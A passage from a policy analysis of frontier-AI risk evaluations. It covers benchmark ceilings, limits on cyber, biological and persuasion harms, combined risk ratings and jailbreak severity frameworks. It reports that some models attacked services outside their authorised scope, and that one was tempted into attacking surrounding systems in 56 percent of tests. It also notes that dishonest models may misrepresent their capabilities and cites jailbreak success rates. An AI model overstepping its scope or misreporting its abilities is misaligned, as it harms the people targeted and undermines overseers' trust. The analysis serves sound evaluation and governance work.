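| SRE-Bench | Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts | Only two of 262 challenges remain |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Astra scored 90% after the adjustment for refusals | Only six of 60 questions remain |
| TroubleshootingBench | Astra scored 63% after the adjustment, and OpenAI suspects that saturation is near | The best achievable score may be well below 100% |
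| PostTrainBench Lite | Still in use | The formula has a maximum that a model can exceed in practice |

The card doesn't explain why a score of 63 percent on TroubleshootingBench would be close to saturation. Perhaps experts would dispute some of the official answers, so even a perfect model would lose points on them.

PostTrainBench Lite gives an AI agent five hours and one processor to improve a small language model through further training. Its score is

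score = (result after training − result before) / (result of a reference model − result before)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The reference is a version of the small model with training in following instructions. An agent that beats the reference by a wide margin gets the same score as one that only equals it.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may also exaggerate what it can do with unfamiliar flaws, because OpenAI thinks Astra may have seen some of the benchmark's old flaws in training. The score may also hide what Astra can do with harder flaws. Even if no answers leaked, the 95 percent Wilson interval for 41 successes out of 41 is 91 to 100 percent. An attacker who needed ten successes in a row would get them about 41 percent of the time if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and 99 percent of the time if it were 99.9 percent.

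METR has reached a similar limit in measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks, so METR could only estimate that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. To measure a 40-hour horizon, testers would need many tasks shorter and longer than 40 hours, and skilled people would need days to time each one. The model's ability could keep growing while testers build these tasks.

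Replacing a saturated test makes it possible to measure further improvement, but the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones. For example, OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, which has 20 recent flaws, doesn't share a scale with the original, which has 41. MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems, keeps the most informative tasks from a 2024 benchmark and replaces the rest. OpenAI already describes it as closer to saturation than the original. A developer that uses a gate can set a new cut-off for each new test, but one that uses a score also has to work out how old and new results correspond, or it can't tell how much a model has improved.

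### Tasks with an end

Performance on a simulated network attack has a ceiling, because the attack ends when the attacker reaches the last objective. Claude Mythos Preview finished the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI reports 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 7 of 10 for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. For an attacker who keeps trying, Sol already provides most of the possible improvement over GPT-5.5. The average number of attempts per success is 1/s, where s is the success rate, so it falls from five with GPT-5.5 to about 1.4 with Sol, and a perfect model would lower it only to one.

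A task like this suits a gate because most of the gain comes while the success rate is still low. But the ceiling applies only to one simulated network. A model that completes the task every time may still be getting better at breaking into better-defended networks. A task ceiling therefore limits the danger only if the threat model contains no harder task for an attacker to attempt.

### Known and new biological agents

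The strongest case for a ceiling is helping a novice make a known biological agent, because the agent already exists and a better model doesn't make it more harmful. At most, advice might make the novice as successful as an expert with the same equipment. Materials and hands-on skill could set a lower limit. In an invented example, a novice needs a correct plan, the materials and successful laboratory work, and the chances of the last two are 20 and 10 percent. If a model raises the chance of a correct plan from 30 to 60 percent, the novice's overall chance doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Even perfect advice would raise it only to 2 percent. The 153-participant laboratory trial found no significant gain, which is consistent with a limit of this kind.

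The limit may not be fixed. Astra's written answers on virology already score far above the average of the virologists who took the same test, so expert performance is evidently not the maximum for advice. Nobody knows whether advice better than any single expert's would also lead to better results in the lab. Hands-on skill would matter less if laboratory automation improved. A model could also weaken the limit on materials by helping someone evade biosecurity screening. SecureBio measures this ability and found almost no change between the versions of Sol (0.726) and Astra (0.728) without refusals. Astra produced the first answer to get full credit, but SecureBio's reviewers were unsure whether it would work in practice.

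A ceiling on each novice's success is plausible, but current tests can't locate it, and it wouldn't limit how many novices try. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, and a model that gives one person this help can give it to many.

The design of new agents has no comparable end point. The harm from each success could grow with the model's ability, and OpenAI has no human expert scores on the same tasks from which to estimate the maximum. Its tests have maximum scores, but these don't limit what a model could design. A perfect rank correlation on the capsid test would mean only that a model had put 1,100 variants of a viral shell in the right order. Models also still seem to be improving. In SecureBio's tests, Astra was the first model to produce workable protein designs within the limits on time and computation.

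The best argument for a limit is that biologists have to test designs in the laboratory, and tests can't go faster than the organisms grow. OpenAI's co-evolution test draws on an experiment that lasted 30 days, and no model can make bacteria and their viruses evolve faster. But good predictions can reduce the number of experiments. A laboratory has to try about 100 designs on average to find one that works if the success rate is one in 100, but only about four if it is one in four. Experiments therefore limit the pace of the work more than they limit how harmful the result could be. Biological trade-offs must also limit the harm, but nobody has established where that limit is.

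### Has persuasion levelled off?

Persuasion once looked close to its ceiling. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to almost 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This advantage came largely from staying coherent and on topic, and once the researchers controlled for that, size no longer had a significant effect.

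Staying coherent and on topic has a task ceiling, because a model that always does it cannot improve at it. The study left open whether models could become more persuasive in other ways. Later in 2025, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had models hold conversations with people instead of sending single messages. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 percent, and better prompts increased it by as much as 27 percent. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

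The diminishing returns therefore applied to model size and short messages, and persuasion can exceed what skilled humans achieve. A limit must still exist, because nobody can donate more than they have. If canvassers persuaded 10 percent of the people they approached and an AI model persuaded 30 percent, a perfect persuader could persuade only 3.3 times as many as the model. But a model can talk to millions of people at once, so its total effect could keep growing long after its success rate per conversation had levelled off. Competition might reduce that effect, since rival campaigns with equally persuasive models could partly cancel each other out.

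OpenAI's 2023 beta framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which covered models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. This was close to the largest effect imaginable, so a model could become far more persuasive than any human campaigner and still fall short of it. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025, it said it would rely on other measures, including restrictions on political campaigning and monitoring for misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added its exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one should expect additional severe harm.

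OpenAI based its decision on criteria that exclude harms that build up slowly and can be undone, not on a ceiling. The findings from 2026 don't refute that reasoning, but they undermine the separate argument that persuasion needs little attention because models have stopped improving at it. Google's level at least requires the company to keep checking. Adding a score, such as a model's effect relative to that of trained humans, would make the level more informative, because a gate at human level wouldn't distinguish among models that have passed it.

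### Can software run out of flaws?

Any ceiling on cyber offence would have to come mainly from the targets, because a model can't exploit a program that has no flaws. Each flaw that defenders fix leaves one fewer for attackers, and if few remained, extra skill would achieve little.

Firefox is a good test of this idea because it is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, and Mozilla, its developer, had already hardened it with several generations of leading AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training for security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser that Mozilla classified as high severity, so earlier models had not found every serious flaw.

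A fixed set of known flaws has a ceiling. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and developed working attacks for 948 of them, or 55 percent. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same testing system. A later model could add at most the other 776, some of which may be impossible to exploit. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws, so danger would remain even after a model reached this ceiling.

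Computing costs don't set a firm limit either. The Linux project cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If that covers all the work, the 948 attacks cost less than $1,300 each on average. An amateur couldn't afford to repeat the whole search, but a state could, and a criminal might need only one of the attacks.

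Greater ability could reduce the danger if defenders got to use it first. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate fixes, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. But a fix protects only the people who install it. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use models with published weights and no safeguards. Whether harm levels off therefore depends on both how good the models become and how quickly defenders find and fix flaws.

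### Limits on automated AI research

AI research needs computation and time for experiments, and a model can't remove the wait for a training run just by thinking faster. If models speed up a share f of the work by a factor of k and leave the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Suppose f, the share of research work that models can speed up, is 60 percent. Doubling the speed of that share makes research 1.4 times as fast, and a tenfold gain makes it 2.2 times as fast. Even if that share took no time, research would be only 2.5 times as fast. The formula also matters for Anthropic's criterion, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. If models could speed up only half the work, the overall gain would approach a doubling without reaching it, so no model could cross the threshold, however capable it was.

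The share f may grow, though, because a better researcher needs fewer experiments. OpenAI says bugs in research code can waste computation and greatly lengthen the time it takes to test an idea, which is why it tests models on debugging. Models can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. OpenAI's NanoGPT test has an agent train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and the agent's score is the share of the baseline training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which is 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A score of 90 percent would mean 10 times as fast, and 99 percent would mean 100 times.

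A score of 100 percent on NanoGPT would require training a model in no time at all, so scores would bunch up near the top even as training became many times faster. Nobody knows how close to 100 percent an agent could get. Computing power probably limits how fast automated research can go at any given time, but the limit rises as companies buy more chips and learn to use them better. A ceiling on the speed of research would not cap its effects, because faster research also produces models that are better at other things.

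### Faster and cheaper successes

A success rate can stop rising while speed, cost and scale still improve. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can analyse programs without their source code, Astra solved about 260 of the 262 challenges within four attempts, compared with about 180 for Sol. Astra also produced about a quarter as many tokens (the pieces of text developers charge for), or about a sixth as many per solved challenge. A later model could solve at most two more challenges but might still use far fewer tokens.

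Irregular estimated that, across all its tests, each success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token. A hypothetical criminal gang with $3,000 might pay $30 per successful break-in with Sol and $10 with Astra. It could then afford 100 break-ins with Sol or 300 with Astra. If each break-in causes the same damage, using Astra triples the harm, even though the gang attacks only targets that Sol could already break into.

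OpenAI considers such gains when it plans safeguards. Its scenarios are a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. But the definition of the Critical tier mentions neither time nor cost, so a model that needs a month and $1 million to break into each hardened system could meet it, just as one that needs an hour and $100 could.

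A drop in the model cost of each success matters less when the model is a small part of an attacker's costs. If an attack costs $10,000, including $300 for the model, cutting the model's cost to $100 saves only 2 percent. Biological work is probably closer to this case, since equipment and labour are likely to cost much more than tokens. Searching for software flaws and running conversations with millions of people depend far more on computation, so falling model costs are a better warning sign there.

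### What does a Critical rating still reveal?

OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Cyber on November 5, 2026, calling it "a major leap in security research". OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Astra had already reached the Critical tier. The table shows the results that Help Net Security and ETV Bharat report.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
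| Tier for cybersecurity | High | Critical | Critical |
| ExploitGym | 32.1% | not given | 48.5% |
| Share of flaws found in a web security test | not given | 32% | 40.3% |
| RemoteExploitBench | not given | Refused every task | 95% |
| Left a service outside its authorised scope alone | 94.49% | not given | 99.93% |

The tier reflects the change from GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber but not the gain over Astra. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra doesn't refuse, but the size of that gain is uncertain. On the web security test, GPT-6 Cyber found about a quarter more flaws than Astra. The gap on RemoteExploitBench looks much larger, but Astra ran with safeguards and refused every task, so its score doesn't measure its ability. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, apparently out of about 20, so this benchmark is already close to its ceiling too.

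The last row concerns behaviour rather than ability. GPT-6 Cyber attacked the forbidden service in 0.07 percent of tests, about 80 times less often than GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI also tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. A model in a higher tier can therefore be less likely to cause harm on its own initiative, even though it could do more damage if it tried or if a criminal got control of it, so the tier doesn't measure overall danger.

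A model's rating also doesn't determine which customers get which abilities. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both Critical for cybersecurity, but they differ in what users can get from them. With its standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4 percent of requests to write an attack that demonstrates a flaw, but it completes 92 percent for approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, a more permissive programme for authorised attacks on customers' own systems.

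OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate sections for the biology tests that bear on the High and Critical tiers, so readers can track models' progress towards a tier they have not yet reached. For cybersecurity, the card has a section on tests for Critical and another on "additional informational assessments", but the framework has no tier above Critical. OpenAI could add one, which would be useful if the company were prepared to treat the models in it differently, for example by refusing to offer them to outside customers. Without another tier, readers have to compare Critical models by their scores, the hardest targets they can break into, and the time and money they need for each success.

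## Can one overall rating stand for a model's danger?

OpenAI used to give each model an overall rating. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 introduced a scorecard with four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, once before safeguards and once after. The overall rating was the highest of the four.

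For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated the model Low in three categories and borderline Medium in persuasion, which made it Medium overall. The persuasion rating, and therefore the overall one, came from a comparison of texts on political topics. The model's texts were no more persuasive than human ones on the whole, but they were more persuasive in 3 of 12 cases.

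Six months later, OpenAI rated deep research, its agent for writing reports from online sources, Medium in all four categories and Medium overall. Anyone who followed only the overall rating would have missed the rise in the other three categories.

In April 2025, OpenAI cut its risk levels to two and dropped the overall rating, and it now assigns tiers separately in each domain. It also removed persuasion from the framework. Under the old rule, that removal alone would have lowered GPT-4o's overall rating from Medium to Low, although the model was the same, because an overall rating always depends on which domains it includes.

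### What the highest category leaves out

Suppose a model creates three independent risks, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. Under OpenAI's old rule, which counted only the highest risk, a second model with a single 2 percent risk would get the worse rating, even though it is less likely to cause a disaster.

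Risks from the same model are rarely independent. If all three disasters could happen only after a thief stole the model's weights, and the thief would then cause all of them, the chance of at least one would be 1 percent after all. Whatever the connection between the risks,

highest single risk ≤ chance of at least one disaster ≤ sum of the risks

The risk in the highest category is the lowest possible value for the overall risk, given the separate risks. It is close to the actual overall risk when one risk is much larger than the others. For example, with independent risks of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one disaster is 10.2 percent.

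OpenAI's categories had levels instead of probabilities, which makes the old rule easier to defend. If each level stands for five times as much expected harm as the level below, four categories at Medium add up to less than one High, and rating the model by its highest category never understates the total by a full level. But if each level stands for only twice as much harm, four Mediums equal one Critical, and the rule understates the total by two levels. OpenAI described its levels in words, so nobody could tell which case applied.

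Under the highest-category rule, the overall rating also stops reflecting changes in other domains once one domain reaches the top. Astra is Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, so with OpenAI's current tiers the rule would make it Critical overall. A successor that also reached Critical in biology would get the same rating.

### Capabilities that are dangerous together

Adding the risks up would still miss that some capabilities do much more harm together than separately. In an invented example, five criminals each work 40 hours a week. With a model that needs constant guidance, each attempted break-in takes ten hours of one criminal's time, so the group makes 20 attempts a week. With a model that works mostly by itself, each attempt takes 15 minutes, so they make 800. An unskilled model succeeds in 0.1 percent of attempts and a skilled one in 10 percent. The table gives the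 average number of successful break-ins per week.

| | Needs constant guidance | Works mostly by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Little skill at hacking | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| High skill at hacking | 2 | 80 |

A model with only cybersecurity skill adds about 2 break-ins a week, one with only autonomy adds less than 1, and one with both adds 80. A scorecard that rates cybersecurity and autonomy separately and takes the higher level might give the model with only cybersecurity skill the same rating as the model with both. Adding the two ratings would place the model with both higher, but would understate the difference unless the levels were exponential.

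Developers can avoid this by writing the combination into a single threshold. OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity does so by requiring attacks without human involvement, and Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness requires two abilities together. But the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, so nobody will define a threshold for all of them. Developers need threat models to pick out the few that matter.

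Some combinations involve more than one AI system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on agents that use specialised biological tools, including ones for design, engineering and planning experiments. These agents can plan, remember, use outside software and carry out long tasks by themselves. A general-purpose model that is poor at designing proteins may still get a good design by running a protein-design tool. If testers examine the model without the tool, its biology rating will understate the danger from an attacker who has both. Rating the tool alone can also understate the danger, because an agent might run it for an untrained person who couldn't use it otherwise.

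The boundary between the two systems is also becoming less clear. In the SecureBio test described earlier, a version of Astra used published papers to rebuild biological AI models, and the rebuilt models had most of the originals' performance. Programming skill, which a scorecard would normally count under another heading, had become a way to obtain biological tools.

### Ratings for biological tools

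RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have built a risk index for AI-enabled biological tools. In the January 2026 webinar *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) presented these tools as a different kind of threat from language models. Tools that speed up the discovery of drugs and vaccines could also help someone develop new pathogens or get round existing countermeasures.

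According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, the index is based on a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. These are different kinds of facts, and how an assessor combines them can determine which tool looks worse. Suppose an assessor grades two tools from 0 to 3 on each property. The first is powerful and mature, but its developer keeps it private. The second is moderate on all three. The grades and rules in the table are invented.

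| Rule | Private tool (3, 3, 0) | Moderate tool (2, 2, 2) | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Capability counts double | 9 | 8 | Private tool |
| Availability counts double | 6 | 8 | Moderate tool |
| Product | 0 | 8 | Moderate tool |

A product of 0 makes sense if nobody outside the developer can use the private tool, because attackers can't misuse a tool they can't get. But if the developer published the tool, the product could jump from 0 to 27 in a day without any change in what the tool can do. A government that watched only the combined rating would have had no warning, even though the capability grade was 3 from the start.

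Manlangit and colleagues point out that outsiders can't test how much the index's results depend on such choices, because it doesn't disclose which tools were its finalists. The obvious reason for secrecy is that a public ranking of the tools most useful for making pathogens would also guide anyone looking for such a tool. Policymakers can use an index of this kind to see how large the problem is, but they can't use it to look up a particular product, which is what people usually want from a rating. RAND has since started a follow-on project, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

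### When good safeguards offset high capability

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, whose risk index combines the results of capability and safety tests. The platform covers models from 15 developers and published its first report for the third quarter of 2025. On its safeguard tests, 40 percent of models scored above 80 and 20 percent scored below 60, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test.

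With safeguard scores so far apart, an index that includes them can rank models very differently from one based on capability alone. An invented formula shows how:

risk = capability × (1 − safeguards / 100)

Suppose risk is capability multiplied by missing safeguards, with each scored out of 100. A model with a capability of 90 and safeguards of 90 gets a risk of 90 × 10 / 100 = 9. Another with a capability of 30 and safeguards of 60 gets 30 × 40 / 100 = 12, so the weaker model gets the higher risk rating. A weighted average of capability and missing safeguards can reverse this ranking. With equal weights, the first model gets (90 + 10) / 2 = 50 and the second gets (30 + 40) / 2 = 35. The two tie when capability has a weight of one third, and with any larger weight the stronger model has the higher risk.

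Each ranking has some basis. The stronger model may be harder to misuse for a customer who can reach both models only through the developers' services. But its rating of 9 is valid only while the safeguards hold. If somebody found a jailbreak that cut its safeguard score from 90 to 20, its risk under the first formula would rise to 72 in a day. The weaker model's risk could never exceed 30, even with no safeguards. The combined number hides this difference in worst-case risk, which is what matters for deciding how well to protect the weights from theft.

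Safeguard scores also depend on how many times an attacker may try. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both added in November 2026. An index based on the share of attempts blocked, 94.3 and 98.6 percent, would treat the two models as nearly equal. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would get through at least once 69 percent of the time with Gemini and 25 percent of the time with GPT-6.2.

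Tests of behaviour are even harder to add into a single score. Concordia AI's platform includes MASK, an honesty benchmark on which only four models scored above 80 and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia AI treats honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, partly because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do. If so, a low honesty score is a reason to trust the model's other results less. Adding a few points to the model's risk rating doesn't account for this, because its capability score may itself be too low.

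OpenAI's 2023 scorecard handled safeguards better than it handled the four categories. It rated each category before and after safeguards, so readers could see how dangerous the model was without them and how much OpenAI relied on them. Gray Swan also keeps results separate, listing every result it has for a model in one report.

### A score with a floor and a ceiling

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system that is partly a gate and partly a score. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework rates the severity of jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, so that companies can describe it in the same terms. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, the Forum set a December 21 deadline for comments and advised against relying on the system before then.

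Assessors grade a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. The first two in the table describe how severe it is, and the last two describe how likely attackers are to use it.

| Component | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The attacker gets about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
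| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can automate the work |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The grades add up to a final rating from Low to Critical, but the grade for capability gain limits how low or high that rating can be. The invented example below shows the effect of these limits. Totals of 1 to 3 are Low, 4 to 6 Medium, 7 to 9 High and 10 to 12 Critical. A gain of 1 limits the rating to Medium at most, a gain of 3 guarantees at least High, and a gain of 0 leaves the jailbreak unrated.

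| Jailbreak | Gain | Other three grades | Total | Rating from the total alone | Rating with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to use, but of little help | 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 10 | Critical | Medium |
| Hard to use, but very powerful | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | Medium | High |
| Easy to use, but of no extra help | 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | High | Off the scale |

The limits keep the other components from outweighing the one that matters most, though those components still affect the grade. Without the limits, a widely known trick that gives attackers almost nothing would outrank one that unlocks the model's full ability. A jailbreak graded zero can still be harmful, and the Forum would leave such cases to a platform's ordinary policies and security ratings.

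A plain weighted sum lets high scores on some components offset a zero on another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a company that deals in AI security flaws, multiplies four components by weights of 0.25, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.3 and adds the results. Its worked example comes to 6.95. If each component runs from 0 to 10, a jailbreak that scores zero on one of the two heaviest components and full marks on the rest gets 7.

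The Forum's draft resembles one that Anthropic published in July 2026, which also grades a jailbreak on four similar components. Anthropic stops scoring if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise it adds the grades to get a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise this level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

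Adding grades on such a scale corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities, which suits parts of a threat that depend on one another. If each extra grade for breadth means three times as many possible targets, and each extra grade for ease of use means three times as many capable attackers, then one more of each means nine times as many combinations of attacker and target. Addition fails when the gain is zero, because a grade of zero leaves the sum of the other grades unchanged when the result should be zero. The special rule for zero gain corrects this.

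One of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level is that attackers may make a jailbreak materially more dangerous by combining it with other known weaknesses. A rating for a whole model could use the same idea. It would start at the highest domain rating, as in OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, and assessors could raise it if capabilities in several domains reinforced each other. The criminals' skilled and autonomous model would then rank above the one that was only skilled. Raising the rating would depend on judgement, but assessors couldn't use that judgement to lower it, so a company couldn't use this step to explain away an unwelcome result.

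Other parts of the design work less well for rating models. Both drafts measure gain against the tools attackers already have, so the same behaviour can get a lower grade later. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have given attackers a large gain, but one that finds it today gives them none, because every scanner detects it. Measuring gain this way is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one achieves little if attackers have an equally good alternative, but it would be misleading as a measure of a model's danger over time. If ten companies' models all became able to carry out severe attacks in the same year, each would offer little beyond the other nine, and all ten could get low grades.

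The two ends of the Forum's scale for capability gain also seem to use different comparisons. Grade 0 compares the jailbroken model with other available tools, and grade 3 compares it with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely unlocked a weak model could meet both descriptions. The ceiling presumably makes the grade 0, because the Forum gives no weight to results that attackers can get elsewhere. To rate models, assessors would need to use one comparison throughout.

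Finally, both drafts cover only cyberattacks. They show how to combine several aspects of one danger, but not how to compare a cyberattack with a biological weapon.

### Is an overall number worth having?

Security teams have long rated software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a kind of problem will never be completely solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so they can decide what to deal with first. The argument also applies to models. A regulator with enough staff to inspect five models out of 50 has to rank them, and a rough overall number is good enough for that, because if it is slightly wrong, the regulator inspects the sixth most dangerous model instead of the fifth.

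A single number is also uncontroversial when one model is more dangerous than another in every domain, because any sensible rule then gives the same order. This may happen often among general-purpose models, whose abilities tend to rise together. Sensible rules can disagree when each model is more dangerous in a different domain. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, has extra training in security work, which may not have made it any better at biology.

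Comparing such models requires an exchange rate between harms. Suppose one model is expected to cause 10 deaths and $100 million in damage a year, and another 2 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The first causes 8 more deaths, and the second costs $900 million more. People who would spend more than $112.5 million to prevent a death will rate the first as worse, and people who would spend less will rate the second as worse. More tests can't settle that disagreement. Even converting all harms to a single unit may not be enough. A certainty of 100 deaths a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths have the same expected toll, but many people would want much stronger precautions against the second.

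One reply is that developers already make these comparisons when they decide how much to spend on safeguards in each domain, and publishing a formula would at least make their assumptions public. This is a good argument for publishing the weights and the results for each domain, but a weaker one for publishing a single figure alone.

Indices of AI companies show how to publish an overall rating alongside its components. The Future of Life Institute gives each company an overall grade and grades in six domains, and the company with the best overall grade does not come first in every domain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the current median. The overall score is useful here because no single criterion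 could show how far companies fall short of what their competitors already do. However, these indices rate companies and their policies, and a good policy does not show how dangerous a particular model is.

Most people could follow a rating with three or four parts, as they follow a weather forecast that gives the temperature and the chance of rain separately. For public understanding, the main attraction of one overall rating is that it is short, but "Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology" is also short, and a hospital and a virology laboratory can learn different things from it.

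A common scale doesn't require a single rating either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for government agencies to publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal bases them on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. If "level 3" meant the same thing in every company's reports, people could compare different developers' models in each domain. This is difficult now because companies define their levels differently.

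The comparison with laboratories suggests that one overall level would still be useful for safeguards that cover every domain. A laboratory's sealed rooms and filtered air protect against whatever germ is inside, so it makes sense to design them for the most dangerous one. Similarly, protecting a model's weights from theft guards against misuse in every domain, so the highest level in any domain should determine the minimum protection, with more if several domains are dangerous together. But a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking does nothing about questions on pathogens, so its strictness should depend only on the cybersecurity rating.

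## How do gates and scores affect the conduct of developers and regulators?

Developers who know what a test result will cost them may change the model, the test or the rule. Under a hypothetical gate, a developer must spend $20 million on safeguards for any model that gets 60 or more points on a test of dangerous ability. If its model gets 61, lowering that result by two points saves the full $20 million. Under a score that instead requires $300,000 of safeguards per point, the same reduction saves only $600,000. Far above the threshold, the score gives the developer more financial reason to lower the result. Removing data about pathogens from a model's training might lower its result from 95 to 75, which would save nothing under the gate but $6 million under the score.

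### Promises made before the result

A gate lets a company state in advance what it will do about a result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards before release at its High level and during development as well at its Critical level. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, outsiders knew which duty applied and could look for signs that the company was fulfilling it. If the framework had contained only a score, they would first have had to argue about what OpenAI should do when the score rose from 70 to 85, and OpenAI would have joined that argument knowing what each answer would require of it.

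Gates still leave some room for argument, because someone has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google leaves more open. It may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose specific safeguards, so its gate commits it more to a procedure than to a particular action.

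### Pressure near the line

A developer can keep a model below a cut-off by making it less dangerous or by choosing which results to report. On the 60-question test described earlier, a model with a true rate of 85 percent scores below the 80 percent cut-off about 11 percent of the time. If the developer runs three versions of the test, each with fresh questions, and reports only the lowest score, that score is below the cut-off about 30 percent of the time. Outsiders can detect this only if the developer has to disclose every run.

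A company can also change the threshold. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The timing doesn't prove that Grok 4's results caused the change, but anyone who had relied on the draft to predict xAI's conduct would have been wrong.

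Gates also give companies little reason to respond to changes within a tier. Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels, so a model just short of a level gets the same verdict as a very weak one. OpenAI gave Astra and the more capable GPT-6 Cyber the same Critical rating, although it restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber more tightly.

### A score for the companies' own promises

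SaferAI's December 2025 study itself uses scores, and it illustrates both their appeal and the disputes they cause. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are divided into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. For each criterion, a researcher gave each of the twelve companies one of seven scores from 0 to 100 percent, and colleagues reviewed the scores for consistency. Companies scored higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider".

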